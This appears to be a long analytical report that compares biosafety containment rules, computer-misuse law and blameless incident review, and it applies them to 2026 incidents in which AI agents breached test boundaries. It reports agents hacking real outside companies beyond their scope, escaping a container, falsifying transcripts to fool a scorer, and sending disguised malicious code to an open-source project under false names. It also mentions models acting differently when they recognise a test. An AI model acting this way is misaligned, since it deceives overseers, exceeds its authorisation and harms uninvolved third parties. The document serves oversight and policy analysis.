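Deceiving the target is a normal part of many hacking exercises, so fake accounts and false denials are weak evidence that a breach was deliberate. Hiding evidence from the people running the test would be a stronger sign, and Anthropic found no attempt to do this in its four incidents. OpenAI's agents put a lot of work into falsifying their transcripts, but in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, they were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly expected to read them.

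Two agents can also do similar things for different reasons. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue its attack when there were clues that nobody had authorised it, whereas Mythos 5 continued despite strong signs that its target was real. Clearer limits might be enough for Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 probably also needs different training.

Replays can reveal such differences without settling what a model believed. They can also show an instruction losing its effect as a run continues, which investigators would miss if they asked only whether the model knew the rule. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder was three turns old.

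Behaviour is the better place to start, because judging it requires less trust in the agent's account of itself. But written reasoning also matters, because it is the most direct evidence that some of OpenAI's agents recognised the limit they were crossing. A reasonable standard would call a breach deliberate only if the agent explicitly recognised the boundary before crossing it, and its conduct or later replays support that reading. Opus 4.7 does not meet this standard, because it thought its target was in scope. The OpenAI agents that wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it meet the first part. For the second, investigators have only the agents' conduct, including the few cases in which one held back, because they could not run replays on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said that model was unavailable even to its own researchers.

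## What laboratory biosafety counts as a breach, and how its committees judge one

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes had been judging containment failures for decades before AI agents existed. They usually have to judge a failure before anyone knows whether a person will fall ill, because an infection can take days or weeks to appear. US biosafety rules therefore require a laboratory to report when a microbe gets past a barrier, and in some cases when a barrier merely fails, whether or not anyone was harmed.

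### Barriers and levels

Most US practice comes from a federal manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (BMBL), which the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* calls the country's overarching guidance. Primary barriers separate the microbe from the worker. They include gloves, respirators and the biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that draws air away from the worker and filters it. Secondary barriers are building features that protect everyone else, such as double doors, inward airflow and wastewater treatment. When a flask breaks inside the cabinet, the microbe has not crossed a barrier. A break on the floor puts it past the primary barrier, though the room may still contain it.

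The manual combines barriers and working practices into four biosafety levels:

| Level | Typical microbes | Main primary barriers | Main secondary barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Coats and gloves; work on an open bench | A door and a sink |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | A safety cabinet for work that may splash or create airborne droplets | Self-closing doors and a way to decontaminate waste |
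| BSL-3 | Serious or lethal disease if inhaled, such as tuberculosis | A cabinet for all work with open containers | Two sets of doors and inward airflow |
| BSL-4 | Life-threatening disease, often with no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | A sealed cabinet, or a full-body suit with its own air supply | A separate building or isolated zone, filtered air and treated waste water |

Biosafety levels describe laboratories, and a separate scale of four risk groups ranks microbes by how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. A laboratory's level often matches the microbe's risk group, but not always, because the level also depends on the procedure. For example, spraying a microbe into the air is more dangerous than looking at a sealed sample of it.

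### Containment built into the organism

The NIH Guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health apply to research with engineered genetic material, distinguish physical from biological containment. UC San Diego's *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* gives safety cabinets as an example of physical containment and lists the organism's purity and inherited traits under biological containment. For biological containment, a researcher might choose bacteria that need a nutrient found only in the laboratory, so that any that get out soon die. The Guidelines' standard for the most restrictive class of host organisms is that engineered DNA escapes, through the host's survival or transfer to another organism, less than once in 100 million under specified conditions.

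On this division, locked rooms and network containment both count as physical containment, because they restrict an AI system from outside. The nearest AI equivalent of biological containment is safety training, which is supposed to keep a model harmless even where no barrier stops it. AISI relied on such training in its July tests. But no lab has shown that a trained model's failure rate is anywhere near as low as one in 100 million. A microbe's dependence on a nutrient stays much the same from day to day, whereas a heading in Mythos 5's notes was enough to change how often it attacked.

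### What a biosafety committee does

An institution that receives NIH money for this kind of research must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee assesses each project before it starts, confirms the biosafety level, and checks the rooms, procedures and staff training. It has at least five members, and at least two of them must have no other connection with the institution, so that they can represent the people who live nearby. Members can't take part in approving their own projects.

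The committee also reviews incidents. Under the draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), it must decide whether the laboratory responded appropriately and whether further safeguards are needed to prevent a repeat. It can decide both without knowing whether anyone caught a disease. NIH can then require further action, and for serious non-compliance it can attach conditions to an institution's funding or end it. NIH has little power over laboratories that take no federal money. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research and that, apart from the law on the most dangerous microbes and toxins, no overarching biosafety law carries enforceable penalties.

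These committees have become more open since 2025. A notice dated 28 March 2025 requires institutions to publish the minutes of committee meetings, according to University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements* gives 1 June 2025 as the starting date and adds that rosters will name every member.

NIH began a wider overhaul of its biosafety rules in September 2025 and published a draft policy on 19 August 2026. The draft would extend the rules from engineered genetic material to nearly all research with biological hazards to people, and would let a single committee member approve some low-risk work. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final version for autumn 2026. Comments stayed open until 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version is published,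 so the existing Guidelines remain in force until at least spring 2027.

The biosafety rules govern what happens when containment fails. A separate US policy of July 2026 limits which experiments may go ahead by restricting "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, researchers must attest that their projects fall outside the definition, and a new independent board will oversee the system. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation find the wording vague.

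### How fast a laboratory must report

The draft would change the deadlines and the events that trigger them. The comparison below draws on the draft and a table of changes from NIH (2026).

| Event | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Definite exposure at BSL-2 | Report to NIH immediately | Report within 24 hours if the person needs treatment specific to the microbe; otherwise the institution deals with it |
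| Definite or potential exposure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 | Immediately | Within 24 hours |
| Equipment failure at BSL-3 or BSL-4 that could have caused a release, although the backup worked | Within 30 days, if the problem is significant | Within 24 hours |
| Loss of containment that could put the community at risk | Within 30 days, if significant; immediately if it involves an exposure listed above | Within 24 hours |

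A full report would follow within 30 days, and the institution would have to post it on a public website.

The third row describes the largest change. Suppose the fan that draws air out of a BSL-3 laboratory stops and a second fan starts at once, so air keeps flowing inward and no microbe leaves the room. Today the institution has to decide whether this was a significant problem. Under the draft, it would have to tell NIH within a day because the laboratory was briefly depending on its last fan. A similar rule for AI labs would have covered the OpenAI agent that broke out of its container on 9 July and then met a second barrier.

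The draft would let institutions report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre. NIH would not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. This protection matters because a laboratory that expects punishment for admitting a harmless fault has a reason not to report it. Laboratories would generally not have to report a minor spill of a low-risk microbe if it did not breach containment and staff cleaned it up properly.

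### When a release counts as a release

The strictest US rules apply to select agents, the microbes and toxins that the federal government lists because they could severely threaten public health, animals or crops. The list includes Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. Anyone who holds a listed agent must follow these rules, regardless of who funds the work.

The federal regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* requires a laboratory to give immediate notice of a release if it causes occupational exposure, such as contact with a worker's skin or eyes, or if the agent gets "outside of the primary barriers of the biocontainment area". The laboratory must also send a completed form within seven days.

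Because either circumstance is enough, an incident can count as a release even if nobody is exposed. If a worker in full protective gear drops a vial of anthrax bacteria on the laboratory floor, the bacteria are outside the cabinet, so the laboratory must report a release. It must do so even if the room's airflow keeps working, the floor is clean within minutes and the worker stays healthy. A laboratory must also report a missing vial, even if somebody later finds it.

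How far the biological agent got is a separate question. Laboratories report releases on APHIS/CDC Form 3, which has boxes for an agent that passed the primary containment, the laboratory around it, or every barrier in the facility. An AI lab could grade its incidents similarly, by whether an AI agent left its sandbox, reached the company's other machines, or got onto the internet.

*Release of a Select Agent or Toxin*, a fact sheet from the Federal Select Agent Program, lists needle sticks, animal bites and failures of protective equipment among the events that count as releases, and states that most reported releases cause no illness. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases. It agreed with the laboratories that 42 of them carried little or no risk of exposure. The other 231 involved exposure, and 945 people received medical checks or treatment, but none became ill. In 2023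 the program recorded 215 reports and one sick worker. If the rule had required illness, regulators would have heard about only one of the 488 events reported over the two years.

Most of the 2024 reports, 190 of the 273, came from laboratories that were not registered to work with select agents. Hospital and other diagnostic laboratories often find out what a sample contains only after someone has handled it on an open bench. The program still treats this as a release, even though there was no barrier to fail. Anthropic's July incidents were similar in that its models went out through connections that were already open, and by the standard of the select-agent rule, the lack of a barrier would not rule out calling them releases.

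The threshold for reporting a release is low, but a report rarely leads to punishment. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. One institution began a voluntary plan to correct its failings, and the program referred another for investigation and a possible fine. It also passed 14 matters to the FBI.

The number of reports also depends on which agents are on the list. In January 2025, regulators removed three species of *Brucella*, which had been among the agents laboratories registered most often. A fall in reported releases after that date would not by itself show that laboratories had become safer.

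### Three judgements without proof of harm

Authorities have sometimes done much more than collect reports, even when nobody had shown that anyone was hurt. NIH's own Integrated Research Facility, at the Fort Detrick army base in Maryland, studies Ebola and other lethal diseases. TheBlaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute* reports that NIH suspended all experiments there on 29 April 2025, with no end date. An unnamed health department official told Fox News that a researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel and had since lost the job.

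The incident took place in early March, according to TheBlaze, and NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, said he did not hear of it until weeks later. Baltimore Fishbowl reports that the federal government never told local officials. None of these accounts mentions an infection. If the official's story is right, the damage was deliberate, which is reason enough to dismiss the person responsible but does not explain why NIH stopped everyone else's work. The official blamed a poor safety culture at the facility, and the weeks-long delay before the director heard about the sabotage is consistent with that.

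The 2019 case involved no sabotage. After inspecting the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, also at Fort Detrick, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select-agent programme, ordered it in July to stop its research. Becker's Hospital Review's *Deadly germ research shut down at military lab amid safety concerns* quotes the institute's explanation that it lacked "sufficient systems in place to decontaminate wastewater". Williams's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* reports a spokesperson's statement that no disease-causing material had been found outside authorised areas.

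If that is correct, the institute had a weak barrier but no known breach, much like an AI lab that finds an open connection before any agent has used it. The CDC stopped the work anyway, and the institute expected to be closed for months. The institute had to show that its waste was safe, even though the CDC did not have to prove that a microbe had reached a river.

An English court reached a similar conclusion in a criminal case, *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). Inspectors had found the bacterium that causes legionnaires' disease in the cooling towers of the museum's air-conditioning system. Such towers give off a fine mist that people in the street can breathe in. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their activities do not expose the public to health risks. The museum argued that the prosecution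 had to prove that the public had actually been in danger from bacteria in the air outside.

The Court of Appeal rejected this argument and upheld the conviction. It interpreted "risks" as the possibility of danger, so the prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria, or even that the bacteria had left the towers. The judges reasoned that the Act was meant to prevent harm, and that a narrower reading would make it hard to enforce until prevention had failed.

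The decision has limits. In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords said that the Act does not cover trivial or fanciful risks. An employer also has a defence if it took every reasonably practicable precaution. The result depends too on the wording of this offence, which is exposing people to risk. Someone suing for negligence in England still has to prove damage. Risk alone is therefore enough to breach a rule that exists to prevent harm, but not to support every kind of legal claim.

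### What AI labs took over

In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 for models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act autonomously to a limited degree. Anthropic left ASL-4 to be defined later. The company undertook to have each level's required safeguards ready before moving up to it, as a laboratory must install safety cabinets before it brings in microbes.

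At first, an AI Safety Level (ASL) described both a model and its safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic separated the two, using "capability thresholds" for what a model can do and "ASL standards" for the protections around it. Biosafety similarly separates risk groups, which classify hazards, from biosafety levels, which describe protections. Both fields need the separate terms so that people can say when a hazard is being kept under the wrong protections.

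Anthropic also followed biosafety practice by acting before it had proof. In May 2025, it applied ASL-3 protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. But the company made that decision itself. Under NIH's draft, a committee reviewing a proposal to study a new microbe with no recommended level must ask NIH and wait for its answer before approving the work.

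Version 3.0 of the policy, dated February 2026, relies much less on the ladder of safety levels. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, but it dropped its earlier promise to pause development if the next level's safeguards weren't ready. A BSL-3 laboratory has no such flexibility, since a competitor working without a biosafety cabinet would not excuse it from using one.

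The ASLs never included the parts of biosafety most useful for judging a breach: a named inner barrier whose crossing must be reported immediately to an outside authority, and a required committee with members from outside the company.

### Where the comparison fails

Pathogens go wherever air, water, needles and hands carry them, so engineers can test a filter with harmless particles and expect the result to hold for a virus of similar size. Microbes do evolve, and some become resistant to disinfectants, but they don't change tactics when a barrier stops them. AI agents do, so passing a test is weaker evidence that a barrier will hold in an AI lab than in a biology lab. A barrier that has stopped 1,000 agents may still fail against one that tries something new.

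The closest thing in biosafety to a searching agent is a person who wants to cause a release, and the select-agent rules deal with people separately. The FBI checks the records of everyone who applies for access. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, and that year's checks identified 18 people who were legally barred. A records check probably would not have predicted the quarrel at Fort Detrick, and a new model has no comparable record to check. An AI lab has to rely on running the model to test its behaviour, and the model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

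Software also takes almost no effort to copy. Microbes multiply too, but they need a host or a culture, and a laboratory can count its vials, notice that one is missing and sterilise the rest. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Software is easier to contain in another way, because AISI could stop its agents by ending the runs, which nobody can do with a virus that has begun to spread.

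The hardest problem in applying biosafety rules to AI is that AI has no agreed measure of exposure. A biosafety officer can ask who was in the room, how they might have taken in the microbe and how much of it there was. Doctors can then test those people's blood and wait for the incubation period to pass. The regulation requires laboratories to estimate the quantity released, the duration, the place and the number of people potentially exposed.

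Only some of these questions make sense for AISI's incident. AISI could state the duration and the place, but "quantity" means nothing here. The number of people exposed might be two, counting only the maintainers the agent emailed, or many more, counting everyone who could have downloaded the project if the maintainers had accepted the malicious code. An incident form for AI would need different questions: which outside machines and people the agent contacted, what access it gained, what it left behind, and how long it could have continued before somebody noticed. Investigators can answer most of these from logs, but nobody yet knows how to combine the answers into a figure for comparing breaches between labs.

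## What computer security counts as an incident, and how intrusions without damage are judged

Computer security teams treat an event as an incident if somebody broke a rule or put a system at risk. They don't need to measure exposure first, and they work out the damage afterwards. British and American criminal law similarly has separate offences for hacking into a computer and for harming it.

### Events and incidents

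Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, give NIST's current definitions, which replaced a guide from 2012. An event is any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt or a software update. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause, so a power failure qualifies. For a cybersecurity incident they use the wording of a federal statute of 2014, which has two alternatives:

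- Something actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. In plainer terms, it threatens to let the wrong people read the data, to corrupt the data, or to keep users from reaching them.
- Something violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

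An event can count as a security incident without causing a loss, either because it violates a security policy or because it puts data at risk. Suppose a hospital forbids staff to copy patient records to their own laptops, and a doctor copies some to finish a paper at home. Nobody else sees the records, and the doctor deletes them the next morning. The hospital has still had an incident, because the doctor violated a security policy. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an attacker who obtains an administrator's password at a software provider. This is an incident even if the attacker never opens a file, because having the password puts customers' data at risk.

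"Incident" is therefore a wider term than "breach". The agents that unsuccessfully probed public data services for weaknesses did not breach containment, but a lab whose policy forbids such probing would have to record an incident. In July, AISI declared an incident as soon as it found the malicious submission on GitHub, before it had assessed the harm, which fits the definition well. However, a shared password and a stolen database both qualify as incidents, so the definition helps a team decide when to start investigating but not how serious its findings are.

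### Getting in as an offence of its own

Under section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if they make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The prosecution doesn't have to prove damage, or even that the person got in. Someone who types a stolen password has made the computer perform a function, even if the computer rejects the password. The intent doesn't have to concern any particular computer. A person who honestly believes they have permission is not guilty.

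The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. The table compares its main access and damage offences with the British ones. The American sentences are for a first offence, and the maximums for intentional and reckless damage apply only if the offence causes one of the harms listed in the Act, such as losses of at least $5,000.

| Offence | What the person does | State of mind about harm | Must damage occur? | Maximum prison term |
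|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 1 | Seeks access, knowing that it is unauthorised | None needed | No | 2 years |
| UK, section 2 | The same, as a step towards a serious further offence | Intends the further offence | No | 5 years |
| UK, section 3 | Does something to a computer, knowing that it is unauthorised | Intends to impair a computer or data, or is reckless about it | No | 10 years |
| UK, section 3ZA | The same, with serious damage or a significant risk of it to people, the environment, the economy or national security | Intends the damage or is reckless about it | No, a significant risk is enough | 14 years, or life in the gravest cases |
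| US, (a)(2) | Intentionally gains access without authorisation, or exceeds it, and obtains information | None needed | No | 1 year, or 5 if aggravated, for example by a profit motive |
| US, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sends a program or command that causes damage | Intends the damage | Yes | 10 years, more if someone is seriously hurt or killed |
| US, (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally gains access without authorisation and causes damage | Is reckless about the damage | Yes | 5 years |
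| US, (a)(5)(C) | The same, and also causes loss | None needed | Yes | 1 year |

The CFAA defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data or systems. It leaves out confidentiality, which the NIST definition of an incident includes. Under the CFAA's wording, an intruder who copies a database and leaves the original intact has not caused damage. If a person had done what Opus 4.7 did to the real company in Anthropic's test, taking the company's data would have been an access offence, while deleting a user's account could have supported a damage charge.

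Loss, unlike damage, includes the victim's reasonable costs of responding to the offence and assessing any damage. If a company spends $20,000 establishing that an intruder changed nothing, its loss is above the $5,000 threshold and it can sue to recover the money, even if the intruder was careful to avoid doing damage.

### Which gates count

Both statutes depend on authorisation, and American courts disagreed for years about whether breaking a rule on how to use a computer makes the access unauthorised. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

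The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. It held that people exceed their authorised access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them. Under this "gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person either can or cannot enter a given area, and an improper motive does not change that. The majority was also concerned that the alternative reading could make an employee a criminal for reading the news on a work computer.

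The ruling did not settle the old disagreement about whether a barrier or a rule defines the boundary. In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. A Lawfare commentary welcomed the decision as settling that the CFAA is fundamentally a trespass statute, but regretted that it did not make clearer what counts as a closed gate.

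Even so, *Van Buren* helps classify the GitHub accounts in AISI's case. In the Supreme Court's terms, an agent that opens a second account against the site's rules goes through an open gate for a bad reason. Using malicious code to gain access to a stranger's computer is more like forcing a closed gate. A review body could record the second account as an incident, because it violated an acceptable use policy, but not as an intrusion.

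The US Department of Justice's charging policy of May 2022, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, does not require prosecutors to show that a barrier was impenetrable, or even that it worked. A failed attempt to keep people out can still be evidence that the defendant knew they were unwelcome. So the weak passwords that Anthropic's models guessed did not amount to permission.

### How testers get permission

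Companies regularly hire penetration testers to attack their computers and find weaknesses. This work is legal because the testers get the owner's written permission before they start. The scope lists the systems they may attack. The rules of engagement cover the methods, the dates and hours, the treatment of any data they find, and whom to call if something breaks. NIST's 2008 guide to security testing describes these rules as giving a team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission. If the team finds a machine that is not on the list, it has to get permission before attacking it.

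Written permission for a security test gives the testers little protection if the person who signed it lacked the authority to do so. In September 2019, police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two employees of the security firm Coalfire inside a courthouse at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building, but the county owned it, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in. The state and county had never agreed on who could give permission. The men spent the night in jail, and prosecutors did not drop the charges until January 2020.

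Independent researchers often have no contract, so many organisations publish a disclosure policy that sets out what they may test. The template that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote for federal bodies in 2020 allows researchers to use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm that a flaw exists. They may not use it to take data, keep access to the system or move to other systems. Once they confirm the flaw or come across sensitive data, they must stop testing and report what they found.

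American researchers who work without a contract or a policy that covers them rely on prosecutors' restraint. The Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, working in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. When it announced the policy, the department warned that calling something research is "not a free pass" and gave the example of someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights, and according to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, it has no effect on civil claims.

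The 2026 hacking tests would fit this definition poorly once an agent had reached an outside company, because the testers wanted to measure a model's ability and nobody was trying to find or fix a flaw in that company's systems. While the agents stayed on machines built for the test, the labs did not need this protection, because the machines' owners had agreed to the test.

British researchers have less protection. In May 2026, the government announced plans to amend the Computer Misuse Act, but people briefed on the plans told Recorded Future News (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*) that the new defence would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. Critics objected that researchers then couldn't show the vulnerability was real, which system owners usually demand before they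 act. Only accredited British nationals, currently about 300 people, would qualify, and they would have to do the tests personally. The proposals did not address whether a test run by an AI agent would count as done personally.

### What a severity score measures

After a break-in, reports often quote a severity score for the flaw involved. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the industry body FIRST maintains and which runs from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 is still in wide use, although FIRST published version 4.0 in 2023. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, the version 3.1 base score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10:

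Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the possible effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if the effect is high, 0.22 if low and 0 if there is none. The other abbreviations describe how hard the flaw is to use: where the attacker has to be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user has to do something (UI).

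A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit, without a login or a victim's help, to gain full control scores 9.8. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87, and its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8. If the attacker needs an ordinary user's login, PR falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8.

Every input to the score is a property of the flaw. Suppose one person uses the flaw to read a version number and then tells the owner, and another uses it to wipe the company's files. The score is 9.8 in both cases, as it was before either of them found the flaw. FIRST also offers optional adjustments for how readily attackers can exploit the flaw and how much a particular organisation depends on the affected system, but neither describes what an individual intruder did.

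A high score for the flaw in OpenAI's package server would therefore be a reason to repair it quickly, but the score, whether high or low, would be almost no evidence of how badly the agents behaved. Much of what happened at Anthropic would usually have no score, because published scores are mostly for flaws in products, and an open connection or a weak password is a fault in how somebody set up one machine.

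CISA rates incidents with a separate scoring system, based on what responders saw the intruder do, how far into the network the activity occurred, what information the victim lost and how hard recovery will be. The score also includes potential impact, so harm that has not yet occurred can raise it.

### Cornell and the Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate the weakness of network security. He designed the worm to use little computing time and escape notice, so it checked whether each machine already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by programming their machines to falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh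 time a machine reported one.

Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would return to machines it had already infected. A machine reached 70 more times would collect about ten extra copies, all running at once and sending out more. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was too congested to deliver it in time.

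Cornell's provost appointed a commission of six from within the university: a vice-president as chair, four professors (one of them a lawyer) and a university counsel. Morris followed legal advice and declined to be interviewed, so the commission worked from his computer files, telephone records and interviews with people who knew him. *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm* (Meredith, 1989) summarised the commission's report for the university's newspaper. A fuller copy of the article, circulated online as *a nice summary of the Cornell report* (1989), lists the findings.

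The commission found that Morris probably meant the worm to spread widely but probably did not mean it to destroy data, and it found nothing to suggest that he wanted the worm to multiply out of control. He had violated his department's written policy on computer abuse. He had apparently skipped the meetings that explained the policy, but he had been given a copy. The commission concluded that he had shown "reckless disregard" for the clear potential consequences. It also found that he had made only minimal efforts to halt the worm and had not told anyone responsible.

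The commission judged Morris without an exact figure for the damage. It could say only that the worm had affected thousands of computers, and it dismissed an industry estimate of $96 million as "grossly exaggerated". It also rejected the argument that Morris had done the public a service by exposing poor security, comparing this to excusing a burglar because he made people more concerned about security. But it found it hard to fault him for not reporting the flaws beforehand, because his field had no clear rules about reporting and his colleagues had given him no clear guidance.

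Cornell decided on the punishment separately. In May 1989 a university hearing board found that Morris had violated the academic integrity code, and the university suspended him until the autumn of 1990 (Markoff, 1989, *Cornell Suspends Computer Student*). A federal jury also convicted him, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

On appeal, Morris argued that the prosecution had to prove he intended the harm. The Second Circuit held that, under the version of the CFAA then in force, he had to intend the unauthorised access but not the resulting loss. Congress has since divided that offence into the three damage offences in the table, each with different requirements.

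Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his access, since he had accounts on several networked computers and could legitimately send email to others. The court replied that he had not used the mail program in any way related to its intended function, but had found a hole in it that let him into machines where he had no account. The same issue arises with OpenAI's package server. Permission to fetch packages from it does not cover breaking out through it, even though both begin with a connection that the lab allowed.

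### Minnesota and the Linux kernel

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota ran an experiment that was meant to do no harm. They tested whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software through "hypocrite commits", changes that look like small repairs but introduce a flaw. Using invented names, they emailed patches to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. By their account, they planned to point out the problem and supply a correct patch as soon as a maintainer approved a flawed one, so that no bad code would enter the kernel.

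The researchers did not ask the university's institutional review board for approval beforehand because they didn't think they were doing research on people. When critics objected, they went to the board, which agreed that the work was not human research and gave them a letter of exemption. The board was applying a legal definition made mainly for studies that collect information about individuals. The maintainers disagreed because the researchers had deceived them and used their time without consent.

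In April 2021 another student from the university sent in a batch of poor patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, thought they were part of the same experiment, but the student said they came from a new bug-finding tool. Kroah-Hartman announced that he would reject all further contributions from the university and began to remove its earlier ones. Within days the computer science department suspended the research, and Wu, Lu and a co-worker apologised and withdrew their paper.

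The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board then had developers check 435 past contributions from people at the university. They found 349 correct and 39 (about 9 per cent) in need of repair, with faults that looked like ordinary mistakes. Of the rest, later changes had already fixed 25, 12 no longer mattered, nine dated from before the research group existed, and the board removed one at its author's request. The board also traced five patches to the false identities and found that maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid one.

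The experiment left no planted flaw in the kernel, but the maintainers still penalized an entire university. They rely on assuming that contributors are trying to help. Once they could no longer assume that, they had to recheck years of work, most of which turned out to be fine. The lack of harm counted only to a limited extent in the researchers' favour, because it was partly due to the maintainers' own vigilance.

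The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test did something very similar when it sent disguised malicious code to an open-source project under false names. The agent's conduct looks worse in one respect, because Wu and Lu planned to withdraw their patches before they could do harm, whereas the agent kept trying after a member of the public had exposed its code. But Wu and Lu knew that the maintainers were real people, and investigators are not sure that the agent did.

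### Review without blame

Technology companies handle most failures in a less accusatory way. In a blameless review, the people involved reconstruct what happened, look for everything that contributed to it, and agree on repairs with a named person responsible for each, without looking for a culprit. John Allspaw promoted the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in 2012, and *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's version. The practice borrows from aviation and medicine, where investigators had learned that people who expect punishment leave things out of their accounts.

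Suppose an engineer deletes a customer database by typing a command into the wrong window. Dismissing the engineer removes someone who will not repeat the mistake and leaves the next engineer with the same two identical windows. In a blameless review, investigators would ask why the windows looked alike, why the command needed no confirmation and why the backup was a week old. Anthropic's open connection, which came from a misunderstanding with Irregular, suits this kind of review because naming the employee who should have noticed would do little to prevent a repeat.

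The method assumes, as Google's engineers state openly, that everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. If somebody broke the rule deliberately, a review based on this assumption will lead to the wrong fixes. Aviation excludes such cases. The US Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own violations to a confidential program run by NASA, but not if the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

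Somebody therefore has to decide whether an act was deliberate before the blameless process can safely begin, and people may hold back evidence until they know the answer. The substitution test, which the psychologist James Reason popularised, is one way to reduce this difficulty. The reviewer considers whether another person with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, the situation is probably at fault.

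The substitution test is a thought experiment when applied to people, but a lab can actually run it on AI models by putting a different model in the same situation. Anthropic came close to doing this with the simulated exercise in which Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than Sonnet 5. By that test, part of the cause lay in the model, and a review of the set-up alone would have missed it.

A model's candour also needs protecting, even though the model has no job to lose if reviewers blame it. This is another reason for a lab not to train a model on its written reasoning, though the lab can still retrain it on what it did.

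### What carries over to an AI system

The NIST definition of an incident applies to AI systems almost unchanged, because it depends on a broken rule or a risk and doesn't require intent. The principle that only a system's owner can permit an attack on it also applies. A company that has not agreed to an attack is in the same position whether a person or a program carries it out.

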